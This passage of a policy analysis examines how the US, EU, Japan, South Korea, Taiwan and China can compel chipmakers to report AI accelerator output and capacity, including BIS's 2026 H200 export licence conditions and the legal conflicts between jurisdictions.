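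AI accelerators should be easier to survey than the equipment used to make them. Each accelerator costs tens of thousands of dollars, a few designers order nearly all of them, and those designers know which foundry made their chips. A maker of vacuum pumps or valves, however, may not know whether its parts ended up in a tool for making phone chips or high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A survey of AI hardware would get better answers from the few companies that buy and assemble the main components than from the thousands that supply parts.

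### From a single survey to quarterly reports

An authority that wanted to track AI chip production would need surveys more often than every few years, because chipmakers' plans can change within months. In 2024, BIS tried to use section 705 to impose a standing reporting duty, but on AI developers and data centres rather than chipmakers.

In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to obtain continuing reports on the most powerful AI models and the largest computing clusters. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent leading developers a compulsory survey in early 2024. On 11 September 2024, it proposed a rule that would have added a quarterly reporting requirement to Part 702.

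The rule would have applied to American companies and anyone in the United States who was doing either of two things, or planned to within six months: training a widely usable AI model with possible security risks using more than 10²⁶ operations in total, or acquiring or possessing a cluster of computers, joined by very fast connections, that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. Nvidia's H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision often used in training, so a cluster would reach the threshold with about 100,000 H100s, or about 50,000 at 8-bit precision.

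A company would have notified BIS each quarter, in April, July, October and January. BIS would then have sent it questions on topics such as its training plans, security and safety test results, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies were over the thresholds.

The proposal would have been a poor substitute for reports from chipmakers. The hypothetical fab could make 100,000 accelerators in about 18 days, but BIS would not have learned of them until a buyer planned to connect them in one large cluster. A buyer that divided them among several smaller, unconnected clusters would not have had to report them.

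Opponents in Congress and industry objected that the DPA is meant for supplying the armed forces and the country in an emergency, and that Congress never intended it for regulating AI. Section 705 requires each inquiry to have a defined scope and purpose, which they read as implying a study that ends. An open-ended duty to report every quarter would look more like ordinary regulation. Recent Supreme Court decisions have strengthened this kind of argument. In 2022 the court required agencies to have clear permission from Congress before deciding questions of vast economic and political importance, and in June 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

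The wording of section 705 supported BIS's position. The section allows the president to require reports "by regulation", and a regulation normally stays in force until someone changes it. The section also mentions record-keeping, which makes little sense if the government may only ask for reports once. The Act's definition of national defence has grown to include protecting critical infrastructure, and nothing in section 705 requires an emergency.

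No court ruled on the matter. President Trump removed the proposal's basis in White House policy when he revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule.

The legal case for quarterly reports from chipmakers seems stronger than the case for reports on AI models, because how many accelerators American companies can obtain, and how quickly, directly concerns the capability of industry, while the results of a model's safety tests are further from what Congress intended. A rule would be even safer legally if it had an end date and explained why annual surveys were too slow. Under section 709 of the Act, BIS would have to publish the rule, allow at least 30 days for comments and answer them in writing. It could issue a temporary rule sooner if it found urgent and compelling reasons.

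Even a sound rule would depend on Congress renewing the Act. If the 2024 proposal had been in force, the October 2025 notice would have been due during the lapse. A separate law requiring reports from chipmakers would avoid both the dispute over section 705 and the repeated renewal deadlines.

### Constitutional objections

The US Constitution gives companies fairly weak protection against a demand for business records. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) the Supreme Court held that an agency may demand information if it has authority for its inquiry, the demand is not too vague, and the information is reasonably relevant. In that case, the Federal Trade Commission had required salt producers to file reports similar to those BIS would want. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the court also upheld rules that made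 banks report large cash transactions as they occurred, so a standing duty to report is not unconstitutional in itself.

Section 705 authorises inspections of premises, but the Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that safety inspectors generally need a warrant to enter a business that refuses them. BIS should therefore assume that it needs consent or a warrant to enter a fab, as the government does for routine inspections of chemical plants.

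The Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination belongs to individuals, so a company cannot refuse to hand over records because they might incriminate it. Chipmakers' best argument may be the same amendment's ban on taking property without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide test data, the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property. If the government promises to keep trade secrets confidential and then discloses them, it may have to pay. A foundry could make a strong claim if BIS collected its yields under section 705 and then published them.

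Companies might also argue that a reporting duty violates the First Amendment by compelling them to speak. This argument has had more success against public statements than against confidential reports. In 2011, a federal appeals court in Washington rejected an investment firm's objection to disclosing its holdings confidentially to the securities regulator. In 2015, the same court ruled against a requirement that companies state publicly that their products had not been found free of "conflict" minerals. A duty to report figures confidentially would be much closer to the first case.

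### Factories outside the United States

The largest gap in section 705 is its limited reach outside the United States. A federal court can enforce a subpoena against a company that does business in its district, and TSMC and Samsung both have fabs in the United States. BIS could require their American subsidiaries to report what those fabs make. It is much less certain that BIS could obtain figures for the parent companies' fabs in Taiwan and South Korea. A court would consider whether the subsidiary controlled the records and whether foreign law forbade their release. A company with no American presence could ask for the exemption in Part 702.

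American companies' records would fill part of the gap. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD would have to report the chips they bought from TSMC, wherever TSMC made them, because the purchase records belong to them. Micron would also have to report on its plants in Asia.

| Figure | American companies that could supply it | What BIS would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Finished accelerators | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | Output of Huawei and other foreign designers |
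| Processor wafers | The same designers, from their purchases | TSMC's and Samsung's idle capacity in Asia |
| HBM | Micron, and the designers from their purchases | SK hynix's and Samsung's total capacity |
| Advanced packaging | Amkor, Intel | TSMC's total CoWoS capacity |
| Chip-making equipment | Applied Materials, Lam Research | Most shipments by ASML, Tokyo Electron and Hanmi |

A compulsory survey would work well for counting finished AI chips. Nvidia, Google and Amazon account for most of the world's AI computing power, so four or five responses could replace estimates that now differ by up to a factor of two.

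They would reveal much less about capacity. Suppose the invented fab is in Taiwan and makes accelerators only for American designers. It can process 10,000 wafers a month and starts 8,000, of which 12 percent are for accelerators. The designers could account for those 960 wafers, but they could not tell BIS about the 2,000 wafers of idle capacity, or how many of the other 7,040 wafers the foundry could switch to AI chips if a customer offered enough money. A government would want to know both figures if it were planning for a shortage or feared a rival's orders.

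## Information powers in Europe and Asia

Section 705 does not cover most of the capacity of TSMC, Samsung, SK hynix, ASML and Tokyo Electron, but their own governments can ask for that information. The EU can fine a company for lying about its capacity, though only after declaring a chip shortage. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China collect factory output data every month for official statistics, and authorities generally may not use the data for anything else. China also punishes some companies that help foreign governments investigate its supply chains.

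### Voluntary questions until a crisis

The European Union's Chips Act, Regulation 2023/1781, has been in force since September 2023. In normal times the European Commission, the EU's executive, maps the industry from design and manufacturing equipment to packaging, and watches for signs of a shortage. It starts with public and commercial data. If these are not enough, it may send companies questions, but they do not have to answer.

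National governments can also ask "key market actors" to answer questions voluntarily. They identify these actors partly by their share of the EU or world market, and ASML clearly qualifies because it is the only maker of EUV machines.

Companies have to answer only during a "crisis stage". For this, serious disruption must be causing significant shortages of chips or materials, and the shortages must be keeping essential products from critical sectors, with serious harm to society, the economy or security. The Commission proposes the crisis stage, and the member states approve it by qualified majority for up to 12 months at a time.

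The act is therefore of little use to a government that fears companies are making too many AI chips. Even a shortage might not qualify. If memory prices tripled but hospitals could still buy and repair their equipment, the shortage would not meet the second condition.

Once a crisis stage begins, the Commission may ask companies about their "production capabilities, production capacities and current primary disruptions". It may request only the minimum information necessary, and nothing whose disclosure would harm a member state's national security. The article does not mention actual output, yield or customers, so the answers would not reliably show how many accelerators a fab makes.

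A company that deliberately or through gross negligence gives false, incomplete or late answers can be fined up to €300,000, or up to €50,000 if it is a small or medium-sized business. The higher limit is about 0.001% of ASML's 2024 sales of about €28 billion.

The fines also give some chipmakers a reason to understate their capacity. During a crisis, the Commission can require certain EU chip factories to put urgent orders first, unless they lack the capacity. A factory that refuses can face a penalty of up to 1.5 percent of its daily turnover for each working day. For a company with €10 billion in annual sales, that is up to about €411,000 a day, so one day of refusal could cost more than the maximum fine for lying about capacity.

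The Chips Act also lets officials use the answers only for its own purposes, which probably excludes enforcing export controls or an AI agreement. They may share figures with a non-EU government only as totals that reveal nothing about an individual company, and only if that government has agreed to keep them confidential. Because ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, a total for those machines would be ASML's own figure, and the Commission could not share it.

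### ASML and the Dutch government

The Dutch government knows more about ASML's shipments than the Commission does, because ASML needs a Dutch licence to export its more advanced lithography machines outside the EU. Dutch statisticians also collect figures on manufacturers' annual output by product under EU rules, but must keep each company's answers confidential.

Another Dutch law, the Goods Availability Act of 1952, lets the government intervene to keep essential goods available. The economy minister used it to issue an order against Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of basic chips, in September 2025 and suspended the order that November. It is unclear whether the minister could use this act, or any other Dutch law, to demand ASML's production schedule or order backlog outside an emergency.

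### The proposed revision

The European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), proposed on 3 June, would replace the 2023 Chips Act. The proposal went to the European Parliament's industry committee, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026). BILL's automated legislative tracker, *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), still listed it at first reading in November, so the 2023 rules appear to remain in force.

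The Commission acknowledges that the present system relies heavily on voluntary answers outside a crisis and produces too little timely information, according to Digital Watch's *EU proposes Chips Act 2.0 to strengthen semiconductor ecosystem*. The proposal would still keep routine mapping and monitoring voluntary, and it contains no general duty on chip and equipment makers to report capacity at regular intervals.

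The proposal would, however, let the Commission demand information before a crisis. The Commission would first need to know of a risk of serious disruption and, at an emergency meeting, consult the European Semiconductor Board, on which member states sit. It could then question any company in the supply chain that sells products or services in the EU, which seems to include TSMC, SK hynix and Nvidia. The maximum fine would stay at €300,000, and collecting it from a company with few European assets could be difficult.

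Companies could avoid these individual questions by joining a new data-sharing platform, which would build a digital model of the supply chain, run stress tests and warn its members of risks. The Commission describes the data as aggregated and not commercially sensitive. If ASML joined, the Commission would have to put its questions to the platform instead of the company until a crisis stage began. How much the Commission learned would depend on how much detail members had provided.

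Under the proposal's introductory text, participation would be compulsory for production facilities that want recognition as "European semiconductor technology initiatives", including plants that make chip-making equipment. This status can help them get public support and faster permits. Companies applying for recognition or support would also have to show how they would reduce their dependence on foreign suppliers and, where relevant, where their essential equipment comes from. This is the closest the proposal comes to a standing duty, and it would apply only to companies that want the benefits.

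The 2023 act requires a company established in the EU to tell the Commission if a non-EU government asks about its semiconductor activities, early enough for the Commission to request similar information. The maximum fine for failing to do so is €150,000. The proposal would also require the company to share with the Commission whatever it gave the foreign government, and would extend the duty to subsidiaries it owns and controls. If BIS surveyed ASML's American subsidiary under section 705, for example, ASML would have to send the answers to the Commission too.

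It is unclear whether this duty applies outside a crisis. Both versions place it in the article on crisis requests, and measures under that article stop when the crisis stage ends, but the sentence that sets out the duty does not mention a crisis. The proposal's penalty clause also cites a similar duty in Article 38(8), but that paragraph contains only a confidentiality rule.

Neither version prohibits companies from answering a foreign government. The platform would be more restricted, because its representative could answer only the Commission's requests unless EU or national law required otherwise. An American subpoena would not fall under that exception.

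### Monthly figures in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Japan comes closer than the EU to requiring regular reports of capacity and output. Its economy ministry runs a compulsory monthly survey of manufacturers that covers production, shipments and stocks, and capacity for some products. The survey's categories include integrated circuits and semiconductor manufacturing equipment. Under the Statistics Act, a company that refuses to answer or lies can be fined up to ¥500,000.

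South Korea's statistics office also surveys manufacturers every month and publishes indices of production capacity and utilisation. Taiwan's economy ministry collects monthly output, including the number of wafers that foundries process.

These surveys would be a good starting point for a reporting system because companies already have the staff and records to answer them. But their product categories are too broad to isolate AI accelerators. An HBM stack and an ordinary memory chip can fall under the same heading, and a count of foundry wafers combines phone and AI chips. Statistical law also generally bars officials from using a company's answers for enforcement, partly because companies would otherwise have a reason to lie. A government that wanted to use the figures to ration chips would probably need a separate law.

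Japan's Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 gives the government a second source of information. The government designated semiconductors as critical goods that December, and its supply plan for them includes manufacturing equipment and materials. Ministries can ask companies how much they produce, buy and hold in stock, but the law as enacted requires companies only to make an effort to answer and sets no penalty if they don't.

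Companies that accept subsidies take on firmer duties. A Japanese company with an approved supply plan must report on its progress every year. Under a separate programme, which helped pay for TSMC's fab in Kumamoto, recipients must keep producing for at least ten years and respond to shortages by raising output where they can. The ministry needs production information to check that they meet both conditions. The subsidy rules do not cover the whole industry. Tokyo Electron, for example, would have to file annual progress reports only for projects in an approved plan of its own.

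South Korea's framework act on supply chains, in force since June 2024, provides for early warnings about goods that matter to economic security. It is unclear whether a ministry could use the act to make SK hynix disclose its HBM capacity, or what the penalty for refusing would be. It is also unclear what production data South Korea requires from subsidy recipients.

In Taiwan, companies that claim the tax credit for advanced chipmaking must document their spending on research and equipment. Large investments abroad also need government approval, so the government learns about TSMC's foreign fabs before they are built. It is also unclear whether any Taiwanese law would let the government demand data on TSMC's packaging capacity or its wafer allocation by customer.

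### National technology and trade secrets

South Korea and Taiwan have special laws to keep chip technology from going abroad. These laws were written mainly to protect know-how, and it is less clear how they apply to production figures.

South Korea maintains a list of "national core technologies", which includes processes for advanced memory. A company that developed a listed technology with state research money needs government approval to export it. If the company used only its own money, it must notify the government, which can still stop the export. Illegally taking a listed technology abroad is punishable by at least three years in prison.

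A process recipe for HBM is clearly technology of this kind, but SK hynix's monthly wafer count probably is not, because a competitor could not use it to make anything. Yields are harder to classify. An overall figure shows how well a process works, while a breakdown by production step could help a competitor find and fix its own defects. A reporting form that included only the overall figure would be less likely to need the South Korean government's approval.

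Under Taiwan's National Security Act, as amended in 2022, stealing or improperly disclosing trade secrets in "national core key technologies" for the benefit of a foreign power carries a prison term of 5 to 12 years. The government's December 2023 list of these technologies includes chipmaking processes of 14 nanometres and below.

The Taiwanese offence covers misusing someone else's secrets, so TSMC would probably not commit it by releasing its own capacity. It could commit it by releasing Nvidia's order volumes, which Nvidia may have shared in confidence. Japan has no clearly equivalent offence for chip data, but its Unfair Competition Prevention Act punishes the theft of trade secrets, with heavier penalties if they are intended for use abroad.

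### China's rules on supply-chain information

Chinese law also requires companies to give the state statistical data. Industrial companies above a modest size report directly to the national system, and the statistics bureau publishes the number of integrated circuits they make each month. That total is nearly useless for tracking AI hardware, because a Huawei accelerator and a cheap power-control chip each count as one circuit. The authorities can presumably see more detail by company, but it is unclear whether they separately collect accelerator output, yields or fab capacity.

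A newer regulation, State Council Order 834, took effect on 7 April 2026. According to the translation in Zhong Lun's *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*, ministries must list critical sectors, monitor supplies of equipment and products in them, and organise reserves of goods and capacity. Yicai Global's *China Rolls Out First Rules on Industrial, Supply Chain Security* names integrated circuits among the sectors concerned. Detailed reporting rules may follow, because officials cannot plan reserve capacity well without knowing how much capacity fabs already have.

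The order itself does not clearly require regular reporting. Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm, says it requires companies to report supply threats in certain cases, but under the firm's own translation of Article 9, companies only "may" report them. In an emergency, the government can organise production and transport, and companies must cooperate.

Article 13 lets officials act against anyone who breaks Chinese laws or rules by investigating supply chains inside China. Zhong Lun calls this an explicit ban on unauthorised investigations. CMS argues in *China Releases Key Regulations to Safeguard Industrial and Supply Chain Security* that the article creates no new prohibition and only connects such work to existing law. The wording supports CMS, because Article 13 applies only when someone has broken another rule.

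Article 36 of China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency without official approval. In serious cases, the authorities can fine a violator up to 5 million yuan and suspend its business. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces export controls, but it is debatable whether it acts as a law-enforcement agency when it surveys an industry, so a cautious company would ask for approval before responding.

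China can also retaliate against companies outside its borders. Under Article 15 of Order 834, officials can investigate a foreign company that interrupts normal transactions or discriminates against Chinese customers in a way that harms or threatens to harm China's supply chains. Officials can question the company and copy documents, and the government can then restrict its trade and investment in China. White & Case's *China issues new supply chain security regulations* advises companies to prepare for questions about sourcing, inventories and supply relationships they have ended.

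A second regulation, Order 835 of 13 April, counters what China considers unlawful foreign jurisdiction. It adds to China's powers to retaliate against companies that carry out foreign sanctions, according to Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026). Faegre Drinker's *China Doubles Down on Anti-Foreign Sanctions Efforts to Protect Its Supply Chains* reports that officials can now ban imports of a non-compliant company's products.

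GvW's *State Council Order No. 834* (2026) finds that the order's restrictive measures largely overlap with older tools, and that the main change is a broader set of triggers for using them. China had already used some of the older tools. In 2023 it took countermeasures against an American data firm accused of collecting sensitive information on Xinjiang, and in February 2025 it blacklisted the clothing company PVH for allegedly discriminating against products from the region. Neither case involved chips, but the first suggests that anyone hired to check a Chinese factory's output could also face countermeasures.

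### When one government demands what another forbids

Suppose an American equipment maker has sold 100 etching tools to fabs in China. It keeps its sales records in California and its service logs, which show that 80 of the tools are running, in Shanghai. The company can tell BIS how many tools it sold without using data stored in China, but it needs the Shanghai logs to report how many are running.

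If the equipment maker sends the logs without approval, it may break the Data Security Law. If it withholds them, BIS can go to court under section 705. If it stops servicing the tools to avoid the problem, China could treat that as interrupting normal transactions.

American courts do not automatically excuse a company because foreign law forbids disclosure. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a French law against giving commercial information to foreigners for use in legal proceedings did not stop an American court from ordering its disclosure. Judges weigh how important and specific the request is, where the information comes from, whether there is another way to get it, and what each country has at stake. In 2019 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld fines of $50,000 a day on Chinese banks that had withheld records in an investigation of North Korean sanctions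 evasion, although the banks had argued that handing them over directly would break Chinese law.

For a large equipment maker, losing access to the Chinese market would cost far more than fines of that size. Companies may therefore fear Beijing's trade restrictions more than they fear an American judge, unless the United States threatens something comparable. They also risk private lawsuits. Zhong Lun cites a case in Nanjing in which a Chinese company recovered more than 80 million yuan from a foreign business that had suspended payments because of another country's sanctions.

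US requests for company information cause milder conflicts with allied governments. The EU's blocking statute covers only the foreign laws listed in its annex, mainly American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, so it does not stop a European company from answering a section 705 survey. In 2023 the US Commerce Department asked applicants for chip subsidies to forecast their yields, utilisation and prices. Korean officials and companies objected, but Samsung still applied and won a grant.

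A company facing conflicting demands from two governments can ask for permission, offer less detailed figures, or ask the governments to exchange the data directly. The last option is the safest for the company, but it requires an agreement between the governments. Companies can also reduce the conflict by leaving records with their local subsidiaries, and Zhong Lun expects China's rules to push multinationals towards local data management. Over time, this could leave headquarters with less data to report, even to a government legally entitled to it.

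In the table, "not established" means that the answer is still open, and does not imply that there is no penalty.

| Jurisdiction | Power | Trigger | Data covered | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Chips Act, Article 25 | Member states declare a crisis | Production capabilities, capacity and disruptions | €300,000 |
| EU, proposed | Chips Act 2.0, Article 38 | Risk of serious disruption and an emergency board meeting | What the Commission needs to assess the risk | €300,000 |
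| Netherlands | Export licensing | Export of a listed machine | Individual shipments | Not established |
| Japan | Statistics Act | Monthly survey | Production, shipments and stocks; capacity for some products | ¥500,000 |
| Japan | Economic Security Promotion Act | Ministry's request | Production, purchases and stocks | None for a general request |
| Japan | Same act, approved supply plans | Every year | Progress of the plan | Not established |
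| South Korea | Manufacturing statistics | Monthly survey | Output, capacity and utilisation | Not established |
| Taiwan | Industrial statistics | Monthly survey | Output, including foundry wafers | Not established |
| China | Statistics Law | Regular reports | Output; further detail not established | Not established |
| China | Order 834, Article 15 | Foreign company harms or threatens Chinese supply chains | Documents relevant to the investigation | Bans on trade and investment |

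## Production figures as a condition of export licences

Section 705 gives BIS little power to obtain TSMC's records in Taiwan. Export controls give it more, because a government can require production data as a condition of an export licence and block the shipment if the company withholds the data.

Licence conditions can also apply to foreign companies. American export controls cover some goods made entirely abroad if they are the direct product of American software, technology or equipment, as Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* explains. TSMC uses American equipment, so BIS can require a licence for a TSMC-made accelerator that has never been in the United States.

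The penalties are also much larger than the Defense Production Act's $10,000 fine for refusing a survey. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the civil penalty for a false licence application can reach twice the value of the transaction. For an order of 50,000 Nvidia H200s at $27,000 each, the price Chinese buyers have reportedly been offered, the penalty could be as high as $2.7 billion.

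The weakness of this method is that it covers only companies that apply for a licence. Companies that sell only at home never apply, and those that expect a refusal have little reason to, so BIS learns most about the trade it is willing to allow.

### What an H200 exporter has to show

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed that it would deny any licence to send advanced AI accelerators to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second and its total processing performance is below 21,000.

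TPP combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the calculation, in which speed is in trillions of operations a second:

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate rate × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so it counts as two operations. The H200's TPP of 15,832 corresponds to about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers. If a chip runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, its TPP stays the same, because the bit length is halved. The MI325X, at 20,919, is within half a percent of the limit, and Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000, is far above it.

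To get case-by-case review, the exporter has to give BIS:

- the number of units it has shipped to commercial customers in the United States for use there
- the chip's specifications, with an explanation of any changes since launch
- evidence that sales to China and Macau stay within a cap of 50 percent of American sales
- a certificate, with supporting data, that the exports will not delay American orders or divert foundry capacity from American users
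- information on the Chinese buyer's security, its screening of customers, and anyone who will use the chips remotely from China or seven other listed places
- confirmation that the chips are not for military use, and the name of an independent laboratory that will test every shipment

The count of American shipments is valuable, but it does not measure total production because it leaves out sales to the rest of the world and chips still in the factory. BIS would learn how much stock the exporter holds only if it requested that figure as supporting data.

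The relaxed policy applies only to exports from the United States. BIS still presumes it will deny shipments straight from Taiwan to China, so an H200 packaged in Taiwan has to enter the United States first. This route gives American officials a physical shipment to compare with the paperwork.

### The 50 percent cap

The introduction to the rule expresses the cap in shipments, but the legal text uses total processing performance (TPP). The combined TPP of a product's exports to China and Macau may not exceed half the combined TPP of that product shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The count runs from the product's first commercial American shipment to the date of the application.

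Suppose a company has shipped 100,000 H200s to American customers. Their combined TPP is 1,583.2 million, so the export cap is half that, 791.6 million, or 50,000 H200s. If the company has already exported 30,000, it can export 20,000 more under the cap. For every two more H200s it ships to American customers, the cap rises by one.

For identical chips, a cap on TPP and a cap on units allow the same number of sales. But if the company sold China a slower version with a TPP of 12,000, the TPP cap would allow almost 66,000 of them, compared with 50,000 under a unit cap. BIS might instead treat the slower version as a separate product, in which case the allowance would depend on how many of that version Americans had bought. The duty to explain changes in specifications should at least bring the question to BIS's attention.

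Because the cap counts past sales, it was already large when the rule took effect. IFP estimates it at about 787,500. This figure uses Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s worldwide by the end of 2025, and assumes that roughly half were H200s and that 75 percent of those went to the United States. With the same number of H200s, the cap would be 630,000 if the American share were 60 percent and 945,000 if it were 90 percent. Nvidia could determine the actual figure from its own sales records, which is a good reason to ask the company for it.

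IFP estimates the combined ceiling for the H200 and MI325X at 817,000 to about one million chips. It does not expect the ceiling to rise much, because American buyers have moved on to newer models. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January.

### Checks on the exporter's claims

Under the rule, BIS "will routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certificates, using any methods it considers appropriate. The rule sets no timetable for audits, does not list the records an exporter must produce, and gives the foundry no role in the process.

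The rule is much more specific about the laboratory, which must have its headquarters and do its testing in the United States, and may have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. The laboratory picks a representative sample from each batch and confirms the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connection speed. BIS can disqualify the laboratory at any time, and the exporter then loses case-by-case review until it finds another. These tests should catch a chip that performs better than the exporter declared, but they provide no evidence about how many chips Americans have bought or what TSMC would otherwise have made.

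BIS could probably check the cap fairly well. It can count the exports as they leave the country and compare the American sales with customers' purchase records, using a section 705 survey if necessary. It would also have to find out whether those customers had later moved the chips abroad.

The supply certificate is harder to check, and BIS does not seem to have expected much paperwork. It forecast 100 more licence applications a year, taking 28.3 more hours in total, or about 17 minutes each. Such estimates are often crude, but 17 minutes is too little time to document the state of the world's foundry capacity.

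The amount of trade under the policy has depended on Beijing as well as Washington. Nvidia had 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025 and had made about 250,000 more by early March 2026, according to IFP. It then reportedly stopped production while it waited for China to approve the imports, and moved the capacity to its next generation of chips, Vera Rubin. In mid-March, its chief executive said that China had approved the purchases and that production would restart. It is unclear how many H200s BIS has licensed since then or how many have arrived. The policy was still in place in late November, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

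### What it takes to prove that nobody loses out

BIS did not say how an exporter should show that its sales do not divert supply from American customers. IFP proposes a method that treats chips in stock differently from chips not yet made.

Selling a chip from stock to a Chinese buyer diverts it if an American customer would have bought it at the same price. IFP finds only weak public evidence of this for the H200. Recorded sales of the H100 and H200 combined fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. But the median price of renting an H200 rose from about $3.20 an hour to $4.00 during 2025, so people still wanted to use them. The reported Chinese price of $27,000 was below the $30,000 to $34,000 that American buyers saw online. However, large customers negotiate discounts and may already have been paying less, so the question can't be settled without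 the confidential prices.

For new production, IFP asks whether the Chinese and American orders need the same input, whether that input is scarce, and whether the suppliers would otherwise have used it for American customers. It concludes that all three conditions almost certainly held in 2026. Its best evidence is Nvidia's decision in March to move capacity from the H200 to Vera Rubin, which shows that the company treated the two chips as alternative uses of the same capacity.

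The simplest way to estimate how much computing power the United States gives up by exporting H200s to China is to count HBM stacks. An H200 has six stacks, and a B200 has eight of the same type. So 100,000 H200s use 600,000 stacks, enough for 75,000 B200s. The H200s have a combined TPP of about 1.58 billion, and the B200s would have 2.7 billion. If HBM is the limiting part and its supply is fixed, the United States gives up about 1.7 units of computing power for each unit China gets.

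Nvidia knows how many HBM stacks it has ordered, but it doesn't know what its suppliers would do with capacity it gave up. IFP therefore drafted questions for BIS to ask each company. The table groups the main ones by who could answer them.

| Question | Who could answer |
|---|---|
| How many chips are in stock and in production, and when are they due? | The exporter |
| What are American and Chinese customers paying, and how long do they wait? | The exporter |
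| Would American customers buy at the Chinese price? | American customers, and the exporter in part |
| How full are the production lines and packaging capacity that this chip uses? | TSMC |
| Would another American customer take the wafers if this order disappeared? | TSMC |
| Would this order delay TSMC's conversion of older lines to newer processes? | TSMC |
| What share of demand for this type of HBM can the supplier meet? | SK hynix, Samsung and Micron |

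IFP suggests that BIS ask suppliers the questions that an exporter cannot answer, and consider whether the exporter's inability to answer is itself a reason to refuse the licence. Refusing on that ground would be hard on the exporter, which cannot make TSMC disclose its orders. But BIS would learn nothing about capacity from a certificate that the exporter cannot support.

The broad wording makes the exporter's task harder still. The promise about delays covers every "advanced-node" chip the applicant sells in the United States, and the promise about foundry capacity covers every American end user of similar or better chips. IFP notes that this includes phone chips, gaming graphics cards and ordinary server processors, so an H200 order that delayed a batch of iPhone processors would breach the rule. The rule protects only use in the United States, so delaying an American company's data centre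 in Norway might not be a breach, though IFP thinks a foreign data centre serving American users may count.

### The case against a strict test

Defenders of the exports can argue that IFP presents its 1.7 figure as an upper limit, because it assumes that HBM suppliers cannot make any extra stacks. Suppliers also plan production well ahead, so a short run of H200s could use parts Nvidia has already booked without changing what anyone else receives. And if Chinese orders help pay for new factories, American customers may eventually get more chips.

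The last point is weak for 2026, because IFP does not expect mass production before 2027 at the new HBM plants that SK hynix and Micron are building. The point about short runs is stronger, although Nvidia's existing bookings could still have gone to B200s.

A more serious objection is that nobody could meet the test as written. When TSMC's newest lines are full and all three HBM makers have sold out, almost any new order delays another customer. If BIS enforced the certificate literally, it would have to refuse every licence that depended on new production, which would in effect restore the old policy. BIS wrote the rule because it considers some sales necessary to preserve American leadership in AI, so it presumably did not intend that result.

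A numerical test would be easier to apply. BIS could, for example, allow exports as long as the average wait for American customers stayed below a set number of weeks, and require monthly figures on orders and deliveries. This test would tolerate some diversion, but exporters could comply with it in a way officials could check. The present test is less of a problem for H200s already in a warehouse, because most of the evidence is in Nvidia's own accounts.

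### Foundries and packaging companies

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also used export licences to obtain information from the companies that make and package chips. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) appeared on 16 January, after chips that TSMC had made for another customer reached Huawei. It requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that any logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or better is a controlled AI chip and needs a licence, unless they can show otherwise.

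They had three ways to do so, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) restated in a notice that April. The designer could be "approved", meaning it had applied to BIS and been added to its list, or "authorized", meaning it met criteria set out in the rule. The third way was for an approved packaging company to vouch for the finished chip. The rule also amended Part 743, the reporting part of the export regulations, apparently to give BIS more information about foundries' newer customers.

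All of this information concerns who designed a chip and what the chip can do. A foundry can satisfy the presumption for every wafer it sells without telling BIS how many wafers it can make. The information would still help in counting accelerators, because it identifies which of a foundry's products are AI chips.

In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce a different regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, which had set up worldwide licensing for AI chips. The announcement left it unclear whether BIS had also stopped enforcing parts of the foundry rule. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* treats the foundry rule itself as the one BIS had stopped enforcing. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, called the position ambiguous in a letter asking the government to clarify it. He was particularly worried that foundries could again send unpackaged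 chips to unapproved designers outside China without checking them.

BIS's notice of April 2026 suggests that it still considered the foundry rule in force. On 31 May it also issued guidance that a related licence requirement, for the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, had never lapsed, according to Mondaq's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau*. Moolenaar claims in his letter that foundries had generally complied throughout. If so, the doubt about the rule's status did little damage, perhaps because a foundry that wrongly ignored the rule could have faced penalties later. But Moolenaar supports the rule, and BIS has not published compliance figures that would test his claim.

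### The rule of November 2026

BIS formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule and tightened the foundry rules on 19 November 2026. The new interim rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", is mainly meant to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the computing power they are not allowed to buy.

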